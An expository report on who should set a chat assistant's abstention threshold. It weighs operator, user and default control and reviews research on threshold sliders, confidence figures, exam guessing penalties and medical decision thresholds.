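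The earlier formula, with a cost for abstaining, gives a best threshold of 0.9 for the customer and 0.2 for the company. Adding both parties' gains and losses together gives a joint threshold of 0.84. If the law or a contract makes the company repay the customer's $90, the joint threshold stays at 0.84, but the company's best threshold rises to 0.92, and the customer, who can no longer lose anything, wants an answer to every question.

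The table shows how much the two lose in total compared with a threshold of 0.84, assuming the model is calibrated and its confidence is evenly spread.

| Who bears the customer's $90 loss | Customer's best threshold | Company's best threshold | Joint loss per question if the customer chooses | Joint loss per question if the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0.90 | 0.20 | $0.22 | $22.27 |
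| Company | 0 | 0.92 | $38.47 | $0.38 |

In both cases, the party that bears the loss chooses a threshold close to the joint threshold, and the other party chooses a very bad one. A company therefore has a strong claim to set the threshold for its customers if it guarantees its answers, but a weak one if it accepts no responsibility for wrong answers.

Some losses fall on people other than the user and the operator. A lawyer may accept a high risk of error, but the judge and the opposing side never agreed to it. Demir points out that false citations add work for overburdened courts, and cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support.

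### Arguments for each way of holding the setting

There is a better case for the developer setting a default threshold than for making it fixed for everyone. With a default, the developer can test a single operating point thoroughly, and users don't have to understand thresholds. A default also protects operators who have no graded answers of their own, and the GPT-6 Luna pilot shows how badly they might choose without such answers. Amazon's documentation gives no general default, so an operator has to pick a number before having any evidence about what it does. But a single fixed number can't suit both the quiz player and the plaque buyer, and the developer knows less about either than anyone else involved.

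Operators can measure error rates more easily than users can. They see many similar questions, they can pay someone to grade a few hundred answers, and they can recalibrate when the model changes. They may also have promised a client a certain error rate. Demir's study suggests that they could even run the whole filter themselves. After 90 minutes of training on Jev's probabilities, a small open model chose and abstained much as Jev did, and its probabilities were better calibrated. A law firm that can't send client documents to an outside service could run that model on its own computers and set the threshold itself. The weakness of operator control, as in the visa example, is that an operator that saves money on every answered question and pays little for wrong answers will tend to set the threshold too low.

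Demir argues that the choice belongs to the lawyer or firm using the tool, not to its vendor, because somebody drafting a first motion without a lawyer faces different stakes from a firm filing an appeal. The argument is strong on who should weigh the two kinds of error. If a wrong citation is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most of the model pairs Demir tested sends more than half of the items to a person, and few vendors would choose that for a product they want to sell. The argument is weaker on measurement. Demir knows of no estimate of how much worse a wrong citation is, and a person without a lawyer is unlikely to have the labelled data needed to find the right cut-off. Such a user can say how bad an error would be, but somebody else has to turn that judgment into a working cut-off.

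This favours having the operator calibrate the system, set a default and decide how far users may move it, while users choose within that range. When they disagree, a simple rule is to apply the stricter of the two thresholds. In the visa example, that gives 0.9 when the customer bears the loss and 0.92 when the company does, both close to the joint optimum. The rule is also easy to build, because software can always withhold answers that the operator's filter lets through. But the operator would pay for the extra abstentions, and might reasonably limit or charge for them.

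If the stricter of the user's and operator's thresholds always applies, a quiz player who wants a guess can't get one when a cautious operator has blocked it. The operator could let users go below its threshold if they accept the consequences of wrong answers, so the person choosing the lower threshold also bears the risk. That works for a pub quiz, but it would be a poor arrangement for court filings, where other people bear some of the consequences, or for users who accept the risk without understanding it.

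An assistant could also infer the threshold from the request, without anyone changing a setting. "What year should I engrave on the plaque?" reveals more about the stakes than "When did they finish the bridge?" OpenAI's updated Model Spec includes a similar idea, that the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend and prefer. Microsoft offers a cruder version, in which the operator chooses between medical and generic content and the service adjusts its sensitivity.

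But most requests don't reveal the stakes, and the quiz player and the plaque buyer may type the same words. An assistant that remembers last week's quiz could answer too readily when asked about this week's plaque. The user also can't see which threshold the assistant inferred, so they can't tell whether it refused because the answer was doubtful or because it misjudged the stakes. And inference adds a step to a task that models already do badly, since many of them barely respond to a threshold stated outright in the prompt. Inference is safer as a starting point that the assistant discloses and the user can correct. For example, the assistant might say that it is treating the date as something to be engraved and will give it only if nearly certain.

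## Studies of people who adjust an AI system's threshold

A threshold control helps users only if they choose good settings. An operator deciding whether to offer one would also want to know whether people want it, whether they would use it, and whether having it makes them more willing to rely on the assistant. Researchers have studied these questions in other software, such as alarms, spell-checkers and email tools, that flags something when a score passes a threshold. A false alarm in such a tool corresponds to a wrong answer from an assistant, and a miss corresponds to a correct answer it withheld. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

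### Whether people want the control

Sleep scorers search overnight recordings for arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professional scorers worked with a model that flagged likely arousals. The researchers set the model's threshold low because they considered a missed arousal worse than a false alarm.

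Three of the eight thought this threshold was appropriate, four wanted it higher, and one wanted it lower. Yet six opposed a slider that would let users adjust it. Kraft and colleagues suggest offering two or three vetted presets instead.

These answers come from a questionnaire, and the study did not test whether a different threshold would have improved scoring. The scorers who wanted a higher threshold mainly wanted to save time. One complained that false alarms caused delays, and another preferred adding a few forgotten arousals by hand to deleting many false ones. The case for a higher threshold is weaker on accuracy. The model found 130 of 160 arousals and raised 80 false alarms, judged by the clinical labels that the researchers had used to train it. Scorers working with the model still missed 72 of the 160 on average, so fewer flags might have saved them time but been worse for patients.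 However, the scorers disagreed so much about what counts as an arousal that all these figures depend heavily on whose labels are used.

In another part of the study, six of the eight scorers preferred to see the model's suggestions from the start. But their arousal counts were more accurate when they scored a recording themselves before consulting the model, which took about twice as long.

Eight people are too few to show how common it is to oppose a slider. Professionals who are responsible for their results may also feel differently about a slider than someone asking a chat assistant about a bridge.

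### Whether people use it, and how it affects acceptance

Most people given a slider will at least try it. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built a mock email inbox with an assistant that highlighted sentences requesting a meeting. Clicking a highlight opened a shortcut for adding the meeting to the calendar. Users were told that one end of the slider would give fewer detections and miss some requests, while the other would give more detections and more false suggestions.

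In the first experiment, 87% of the participants who saw the slider moved it from its default position. Participants with the slider rated their control over the assistant at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 among those without it. Participants who learned that the assistant was only 50% accurate felt less in control than those who did not. But nobody in this experiment used the assistant after setting the slider, so participants may have moved it mostly out of curiosity. The experiment doesn't show that people would return to the slider when their needs changed.

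In the second experiment, 325 participants handled 20 emails with an assistant that got half of them right. One version made eight false alarms and two misses, and the other made two false alarms and eight misses. Participants rated the version with more false alarms as 13 percentage points more accurate. They also accepted it more readily, scoring it 5.65 out of 7 compared with 5.12 on a combined measure that included helpfulness and willingness to use it again. The researchers had expected people to prefer the version with fewer false alarms.

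Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this was because false alarms took users less effort to handle. Users can dismiss a wrong highlight at a glance, but when the system misses a request, they have to read the email carefully and enter the meeting by hand. The number of meeting requests could also have affected the ratings. The published counts imply that 13 of the 20 emails contained a request in the version with more misses, but only 7 in the other, so participants with the first version had more meetings to schedule as well as less help finding them.

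The result is also a poor guide to how people would feel about wrong answers from a chat assistant. Someone reading an email can see at once that a highlighted sentence isn't a meeting request, but the plaque buyer would have to go to the archive to find out that 1471 is wrong. The result therefore supports a low threshold mainly where users can check answers easily.

The slider made people more accepting of the version with many misses. Acceptance of that version fell after people used it, by 0.81 points among participants who had seen no slider, accuracy figure or explanation beforehand, but by only 0.17 among those who had seen the slider. These groups were small, with 23 and 18 people. The slider made no detectable difference to acceptance of the version with more false alarms.

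This improvement can't have come from good settings, because participants were randomly assigned a version of the assistant and the slider didn't change it. They may have liked feeling in control, or the slider's labels may have prepared them for mistakes. A gauge showing that the assistant was 50% accurate seemed to help almost as much, which fits the second explanation. Kocielnik and colleagues measured satisfaction and acceptance, but their design could not measure how well people chose settings. An operator who judged a threshold control by user satisfaction alone could conclude that it worked even if it had no effect on the assistant.

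Giving people control can also improve results indirectly, by persuading them to use a good system they would otherwise reject. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's reluctance to rely on algorithms they know are imperfect. In three studies, participants with a financial incentive to forecast accurately chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes participants could make.

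These studies measured performance as well as preference, but they don't show that people's changes improved the algorithm's forecasts. Participants could do better just by relying on the algorithm more often, even if their changes made its forecasts slightly worse. They also modified individual forecasts rather than setting a threshold for many future answers. Still, the finding supports letting users move a threshold within a limited range. A little control might keep them from abandoning a useful assistant after a few mistakes, and the limits would reduce the harm from poor settings.

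### Whether people choose good settings

Researchers can judge whether a setting is good only if they know how bad each kind of error is for the person choosing it. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) decided how bad each kind of error would be, so they could calculate the best setting and compare it with the one people chose.

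Their first experiment used a simulated production line, with results from 69 engineering students. A detector showed a red light for a product that was probably faulty and a green light for one that was probably intact, and the students decided whether to make or reject each product. They set the detector's threshold and could change it after every ten products. The researchers told them whether 15% or 85% of the products were faulty, and that they would lose 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, or the other way round.

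The best setting comes from the same kind of calculation as an abstention threshold. If the penalty is 120 for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, the light should turn red when the chance of a fault exceeds 50/170, or 29%. If the penalties are reversed, it should turn red when the chance exceeds 120/170, or 71%.

One group of students could see how often each light would be right at any setting they considered. Another group could see what share of faulty products and what share of intact products the detector would classify correctly. The table converts each group's average settings into the chance of a fault at which the light turned red.

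| Share of products that are faulty | More costly error | Best cut-off | Set by students who saw how often each light is right | Set by students who saw detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| 15% | False alarm | 71% | 55% | 36% |
| 85% | Miss | 29% | 46% | 72% |
| 85% | False alarm | 71% | 50% | 84% |

Both groups responded to the costs in the right direction, but far too weakly. The students who saw how often each light was right kept the cut-off close to 50%, which minimises the number of errors but ignores their costs. The other group's cut-offs depended more on how common faults were, although the best cut-off, expressed this way, doesn't depend on that. A third group, which saw neither figure, scored worst. Even after practice, the students gave the costs too little weight.

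A second experiment, with 54 students, had a similar result. Faults occurred in 30% of products, and the best cut-off was 71% under one set of costs and 15% under another. Students who saw how often each light was right chose 61% and 39% on average.

Many students said they had looked for a setting that gave about 95% confidence in one kind of result and about 85% in the other. Botzer and colleagues point out that all of them had taken statistics courses, where 95% is a familiar standard. An abstention dial marked in percentages could also lead users to choose familiar numbers.

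The experiments had no group with a fixed default, but the published detection rates can be used to estimate how such a group would have done. In the first experiment, a default that minimised the number of errors would have lost about 5.6 points per product, close to the 5.0 lost with the best settings. The students lost 8.7 points if they saw how often each light was right, 9.9 if they saw detection rates and 11.8 if they saw neither. Poor settings caused only part of these losses, because the students also went against the light for 5% to 10% of products. Even so, they would probably have struggled to beat a good default. Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating thresholds from a formula and setting them automatically whenever possible.

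Two earlier studies had mixed results. In a 1998 study by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen, people who adjusted a warning threshold performed almost as well as people with an automatically optimised one, although about 30% of their adjustments went in the wrong direction. In a 2002 study by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes, users of a forecasting system were more satisfied when they could change its display and forecasting model. Their accuracy did not improve overall, because some chose worse models. But those who chose accurate models did better than people who received the same models without a choice, so having control may help those who use it well.

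Asking people which setting they prefer does not reliably show which one they perform better with. In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021), 47 people corrected texts with a simulated spell-checker whose threshold the researchers varied. The better threshold depended on the person's ability and the difficulty of the text. On easier passages, a more sensitive spell-checker reduced the errors of the more able participants by 30%. But participants were not significantly more likely to prefer the threshold with which they had performed better.

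With only 47 participants, the study could have missed a modest link between preference and performance. It also counted every error equally. Participants didn't set the threshold themselves, so the study didn't measure how well people choose one. It does show that the same threshold can help one person and hinder another, even when errors are equally serious for both. This is another reason to make thresholds adjustable, but users may not be able to work out which setting suits them by themselves.

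### Why good settings are hard to find

*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) reports that users struggle to work out the correct threshold, especially because they react strongly to false alarms, and that they have trouble collecting the information they need to work it out.

Collecting that information is probably even harder with an assistant that abstains. Users see every "I don't know", but they rarely learn whether the withheld answer was right, and they may never discover that an answer they accepted was wrong. If the plaque buyer's assistant declines twenty questions and gives one wrong date that nobody checks, the buyer will notice the refusals but not the error, and may lower the threshold. The students on the simulated production line had a much easier task, because they learned the result and cost of every decision within seconds.

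An operator that has graded a sample of answers could show users what each setting would have done on past questions, for example "answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 2 of those wrong". Botzer and colleagues' results suggest that showing how often answers are right would help, but wouldn't be enough to make people take costs into account. Gadala and colleagues note that some vendors sell tools with adjustable thresholds but no guidelines for choosing one, and that an adjustable threshold lets an organisation shift responsibility for some failures to its users. Users who aren't shown how each setting performs take on that responsibility without the information they need to choose well.

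### Sliders, presets and defaults

Users who adjust a threshold too little may still do better than they would with a fixed default. Suppose half of an assistant's users need a threshold of 0.5, the other half need 0.9, and the model's confidence is evenly spread as in the earlier examples. The best single default is about 0.83. Users with that default score an average of 0.067 points per question less than they would with their ideal settings, by the earlier formula for the loss from a wrong setting.

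Users might respond to their costs about a quarter as strongly as they should, roughly as the students did in Botzer and colleagues' first experiment. If so, and if their settings centre on 0.75, the two groups would choose about 0.70 and 0.80. They would lose only 0.045 points per question, which is less than they would lose with the default.

That advantage depends on users within each group choosing similar settings. If individual choices typically differed from 0.70 and 0.80 by more than about eight percentage points, the default would be better on average. The students' settings varied far more than that. An experiment that reported only average settings could therefore make a slider look helpful when it harmed many of the people using it.

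Presets would prevent small misjudgements, but choosing the wrong preset could do a lot of harm. With two presets at 0.5 and 0.9, users who picked the right one would lose nothing. But if more than about one in seven picked the wrong one, the default of 0.83 would again be better overall. Most of the harm would come from people who needed 0.9 and chose 0.5. An operator could reduce this risk by placing the presets closer together, or by naming them after how people intend to use the answer, such as "a guess is fine" and "I will act on this without checking".

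There is little evidence for presets over sliders. Kraft and colleagues based their suggestion on what eight people said they wanted, and neither they nor Kocielnik and colleagues compared the two kinds of control. The clearest argument for presets is still the technical one from Ortiz's video experiment, where the model's confidence scores clustered at a few round numbers.

### An experiment that would settle the question

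None of these studies had people set how readily a language model abstains and then measured how well that setting served them. A suitable experiment would use an external filter with recalibrated scores, so that the model couldn't ignore the setting. It would assign several hundred people at random to one of five versions of the same assistant:

- a fixed default, which the researchers had tuned on a separate group of users
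- a slider
- three named presets
- a slider that looked the same but left the threshold at the default
- a form that asked how bad an error would be and calculated the threshold from the reply

The disconnected slider would let researchers separate the effect of feeling in control from the effect of a better setting. They would have to explain the deception afterwards, and they should use this version only for tasks where a wrong answer does no harm.

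In the first part, the researchers would assign the costs and pay participants accordingly. An error might cancel out one correct answer in some rounds and nine in others, so the best threshold would move between 0.5 and 0.9. This would show whether people adjust the threshold enough when the stakes change.

In the second part, participants would bring their own questions. Before seeing any threshold control, they would repeatedly choose between batches of answers, such as 90 answers with 15 wrong or 60 answers with 3 wrong. The researchers would use these choices to estimate how participants weigh errors against missing answers. They would fix those weights before participants chose a threshold, so that participants couldn't justify a poor setting afterwards by changing what they said they wanted.

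The software would store every answer, including the withheld ones, and experts would grade them all. The researchers could then calculate what each participant would have scored at every threshold, using that person's own questions and costs. The main result would be the difference between the participant's score at the chosen threshold and at the default. Since people may check doubtful answers or ignore them, the researchers should also compare the quality of final decisions across the five groups.

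The experiment should run for several weeks, and researchers should record satisfaction and continued use separately from the scores. Half of the participants would learn whether each answer, given or withheld, was right, and the other half would know only about the errors they noticed themselves. If people chose well only with full feedback, the operator would do best to show users the results of their settings. If they chose badly either way but the form beat the default, the operator should ask users about their stakes and let software set the threshold.

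## Studies of how people read confidence figures and respond to penalties

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from related tasks. To choose a threshold well, a user has to understand the percentage, know how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer, and act on both. Researchers have studied these abilities separately, in people who read chatbot answers, sit exams or decide on medical treatment.

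### What people think a confidence figure means

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock answers with high or low confidence ratings. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

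These readings would lead to different settings on an abstention dial. A user who thinks 90% means that 90% of each answer is accurate may expect one false sentence in a ten-sentence biography and set the dial accordingly. Another who thinks the software has verified everything above 90% may stop checking the answers they receive. One participant said they would want 100% for a question about medication, a threshold that would make the assistant decline almost every question.

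Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and most versions included a confidence rating, source icons or both. Ratings took several forms, including a "high" or "low" label and a percentage (85% or 30%). Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

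Participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The form of the indicator also had only small effects. Participants trusted percentages slightly less than labels, although most of the interviewees had preferred percentages.

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the form of the indicator no longer detectably affected trust. A confidence figure adds nothing at that point, so this result doesn't count against using indicators. Trust fell more among people who had seen high confidence (by 0.57 points on average, compared with 0.41). Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious ratings may be preferable because confident errors do more damage. But high confidence had also raised trust beforehand, so some of the extra fall may just reflect the higher starting point.

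The participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose, so the experiment may understate how much a confidence figure affects someone about to act on an answer. It also did not directly test how people choose a threshold. In the team's survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and games. People seem to recognise that some questions call for more caution, even if they disagree about what the percentage means.

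### Confidence figures that are too high or too low

Most people don't notice when an AI system's confidence is wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

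In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. The table shows how often participants noticed the mismatch, how often they adopted the AI's advice, and how many percentage points they gained in accuracy.

| Average stated confidence | Noticed, no help | Adopted advice, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Noticed, with help | Adopted advice, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
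|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% (correct) | – | 57% | 11.9 | – | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

When the stated confidence was off by ten points, people lost about two-fifths of the benefit of the AI's advice. Telling them about the error helped them notice it but barely improved their results. With the overconfident AI, they followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice. They seem to have lost faith in the AI's answers as well as its confidence figures, when they could have just subtracted ten points from each figure. The researchers' explanation may have contributed, because its example was an AI that claimed 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

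Chatbot users may be even less likely than these participants to notice miscalibration. The participants judged each photograph themselves first, whereas someone who asks when a bridge was finished usually has no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's. An operator should therefore recalibrate the scores behind a threshold control instead of relying on a warning that they are too high.

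### Moving a criterion too little

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions based on noisy evidence, describes a person as saying "yes" when the evidence passes some criterion. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the formula for the best criterion. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, the best criterion is

*c* = ln β / *d*′

where β is how many times worse a wrong "yes" is than a wrong "no", and *d*′ measures how well the person can tell the two cases apart. A criterion of 0 is neutral.

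This is the abstention threshold in another form. At the best criterion, the odds that "yes" is right are β to 1. If a wrong "yes" is nine times as bad, the person should require odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, before saying "yes". Someone who moves the criterion halfway from neutral to the best setting requires odds of √9 to 1, which is 3 to 1, or 75%. Someone who moves it a quarter of the way requires about 63%.

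People tend to move their decision criterion in the right direction, but by less than would earn them the most. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reports this result in each of five experimental conditions, with about 200 people per condition. Some conditions varied the rewards and others varied what people had reason to expect. In another, people had to separate high-confidence decisions from low-confidence ones, which resembles deciding whether an answer is good enough to give.

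In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, people under-adjusted less when they set the criterion explicitly than when they classified one case at a time. If the same is true for penalties, users might do better with a threshold control than by weighing a displayed probability for each answer. But that experiment varied how common each category was, not the penalties for mistakes, and Botzer and colleagues' students still moved their thresholds far too little, even though they also set them explicitly.

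These laboratory tasks involve simple judgements with known rewards, so they are a better guide to the direction of users' mistakes than to their size. They suggest that a user with unusually high or low stakes will choose a setting too close to the middle.

### Exams that reward blank answers

Exams show how people act when they know the exact penalty for an error. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2019), in *Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls*, analysed 9,906 tests from a mathematics contest in Madrid for students aged 10 to 17. Every question had five options, and a correct answer earned 5 points. Errors and blanks both scored 0 on the first 13 questions, but a blank earned 1 point on the last 12.

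When a blank earns 1 point and a correct answer earns 5, the confidence threshold for answering is 20%, the same as in exams that deduct a quarter of a point for an error. Even a blind guess therefore scores no worse on average than a blank. Yet students left an average of 4.82 of the 12 questions (40%) blank, compared with 0.65 of 13 when blanks earned nothing.

Girls left 5.40 of the last 12 questions blank on average, and boys 4.51. Girls had already left more blank in the first part, and the reward for blanks widened the gap by 0.14 standard deviations. The gap in scores also widened, by 0.05 standard deviations, which moved girls down about ten places in rankings where the average position was around 1,000. Answers to Iriberri and Rey-Biel's questionnaire suggested that risk aversion was the main cause, ahead of confidence. The rewarded questions always came last, but in earlier contests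 with one scoring rule throughout, girls did not fall further behind in the second half.

*Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2014) reports a controlled experiment in which 406 people answered practice questions for an American history exam. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for errors. When there was a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although they knew as much and were equally confident. Attitudes to risk explained less than half of the difference. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored worse.

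The gap is not the same everywhere. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* found it among Turkish university applicants on the quantitative track, but it reversed in their literature questions. The effect on results also varies:

- When Chile removed the penalty from its university entrance exam, the gender gap in scores narrowed, mainly among high performers, according to *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap* (2020).
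- In Turkey, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, found that women and high-ability students were more averse to risk, but that this had little effect on scores.
- *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, a field experiment with more than 500 Spanish undergraduates, found that penalties did not harm women.

The wording of the incentive matters too. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that penalising errors and rewarding blanks are equivalent only for people who are neutral about risk. For people who dislike risk, penalties should produce more blanks, as Iriberri and Rey-Biel explain. (*I-CALM* found the opposite in language models, which responded more to a reward for abstaining.)

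On an exam, the examiner sets the penalty for a wrong answer, so researchers can call excessive caution a mistake. With a threshold control, a user who dislikes risk may dislike wrong answers more, and the threshold should reflect that. But some of this caution makes less sense for a setting that covers many questions. Suppose each answer has a 60% chance of being right, and a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. Answering one question carries a 40% chance of ending up worse off, but over 100 independent questions that chance falls to about 2%. A user who sets the threshold with a single embarrassing error in mind may therefore give up more than they intend.

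### How medicine turns a trade-off into a threshold

Doctors have the same difficulty naming a percentage, and *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a method that avoids it. The method starts from the risk of disease at which a patient would choose treatment, because that threshold shows how the patient weighs a missed disease against needless treatment.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, ask how many men a doctor would biopsy to find one high-grade prostate cancer. A doctor who would biopsy at most ten accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found. That doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, so the threshold for a biopsy is a 10% risk. A limit of 20 biopsies gives a threshold of 5%.

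Doctors can use the same ratio to decide whether a new test is worth using. Suppose 25 of 100 men have high-grade cancer. Biopsying everyone finds all 25 but puts 75 men through a needless biopsy. A blood test selects 72 men, of whom 22 have cancer, so it misses three cancers and avoids 25 needless biopsies. For a doctor who would accept at most nine needless biopsies to find one cancer, avoiding 25 is worth about 2.8 cancers, slightly less than the three missed, so biopsying everyone is better. For a doctor who would accept at most four, avoiding 25 is worth 6.25 cancers, so the blood test is better.

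It is enough to find a range of reasonable thresholds instead of the one correct threshold. In the 2016 paper, a urologist argues for a biopsy threshold between a 5% and a 20% risk of cancer. Biopsy causes infection in about 4% of men, so the risk of cancer should at least exceed that, and few patients would refuse a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. An operator could use similar reasoning to limit a threshold control to settings that a sensible user might want.

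The question is easy to misread, though, because "ten biopsies per cancer" could describe the average over all the men the doctor biopsies or the man at lowest risk among them. Only the second reading gives a 10% threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, avoid the problem by having the doctor think of ten patients in similar health with similar preferences.

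People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Hamm, Seaberg and colleagues (2016), in *Does Medical Education Provide a Shared Understanding of the Treatment Threshold Probability*, surveyed 735 clinicians, students and patients about when to give antibiotics for a suspected strep throat. Respondents stated a threshold directly and answered three kinds of question about how good or bad the outcomes were. The directly stated thresholds averaged 59%, while those calculated from the other answers averaged 43%. A 59% threshold implies that needless antibiotics are about 1.4 times as bad as a missed infection, while a 43% threshold implies that they are only three-quarters as bad.

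*Benefit or Harm Framing Influences People's Reported Threshold Probabilities* (Hamm, 2015) reports that people's precise answers contradicted their own view of which mistake was worse between 5% and 52% of the time, depending on the method. The trade-off question, which asked how many people suffering the lesser error would be as bad as one suffering the greater, caused the fewest technical problems, partly because its format made incoherent answers impossible. When Hamm and colleagues kept only the reasonable answers, the methods agreed much better, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. People may therefore have a rough threshold in mind that they struggle to express as a number.

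Medical thresholds also depend on people acting on them. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, propose basing the method on regret, because people routinely violate the standard theory of rational choice. Failure to act on a threshold is less of a problem for abstention, because software applies the threshold the user has chosen.

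### Asking for a trade-off in a product

An assistant could replace the percentage with a question such as this:

*Imagine ten doubtful answers, each as likely to be right as the others. Seven are right and three are wrong, but you can't tell which. Would you rather see all ten, or "I don't know" ten times?*

If a user would rather see ten answers, seven right and three wrong, than see none, their threshold is below 70%, and if they would rather see none, it is above 70%. The product could then change the numbers, perhaps to nine right and one wrong, until the user finds the choice difficult. A plaque buyer for whom an error is nine times as bad as a right answer is good would find it difficult at nine right and one wrong, which gives a threshold of 90%. The quiz player would want to see the answers even if only one in ten were right.

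This question has two advantages over asking how bad an error would be. It accounts for the downside of abstaining, because the user compares the ten answers with ten refusals and can consider what they would do after each refusal. It also makes clear that all ten answers are equally doubtful. Asking only how many errors per hundred answers the user would accept would produce an error limit, which usually leads to a lower threshold.

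The product could also ask whether it is worse to give a wrong answer or to withhold a right one. If a user says a wrong answer is worse, their threshold must be above 50% to be consistent, so the product can catch contradictions like those in Hamm's survey and ask again. This trade-off question asks about something users can picture, but nobody has shown that it would produce better settings than a slider, and the medical evidence comes mostly from people reasoning about disease, not about chatbots.

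### The default threshold

Many users will never answer such a question or open a settings menu, but it is not known how many would leave an abstention threshold unchanged in everyday use. In Kocielnik and colleagues' email experiment, 87% of participants moved the slider, but they had it in front of them as part of the task. Warren and colleagues' survey suggests much less interest in ordinary use, since asking a chatbot for its confidence was among the least common ways of checking an answer.

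A bad default can outweigh the benefit of letting people change it. In the earlier example, half of the users need a threshold of 0.5 and half need 0.9. A fixed threshold of 0.83 loses an average of 0.067 points per question compared with giving everyone their ideal setting. An adjustable threshold that defaults to 0.5 loses 0.4 points if nobody changes it. If half of the users who need 0.9 switched to it, the loss would still be 0.2, three times that of the fixed threshold. Even if everyone who changed the setting chose their ideal one, more than five in six of the users who need 0.9 would have to switch before the adjustable assistant did better than the fixed one.

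The best default also depends on which users keep it. If 80% of them need a threshold of 0.5 and 20% need 0.9, the best default falls from 0.83 to 0.72. If the proportions are reversed, it rises to 0.88. An operator should tune the default to the people who keep it, and not assume that they resemble those who change it. People with high stakes might be more likely to look for the setting, but some of them might not realise that the assistant can be wrong.
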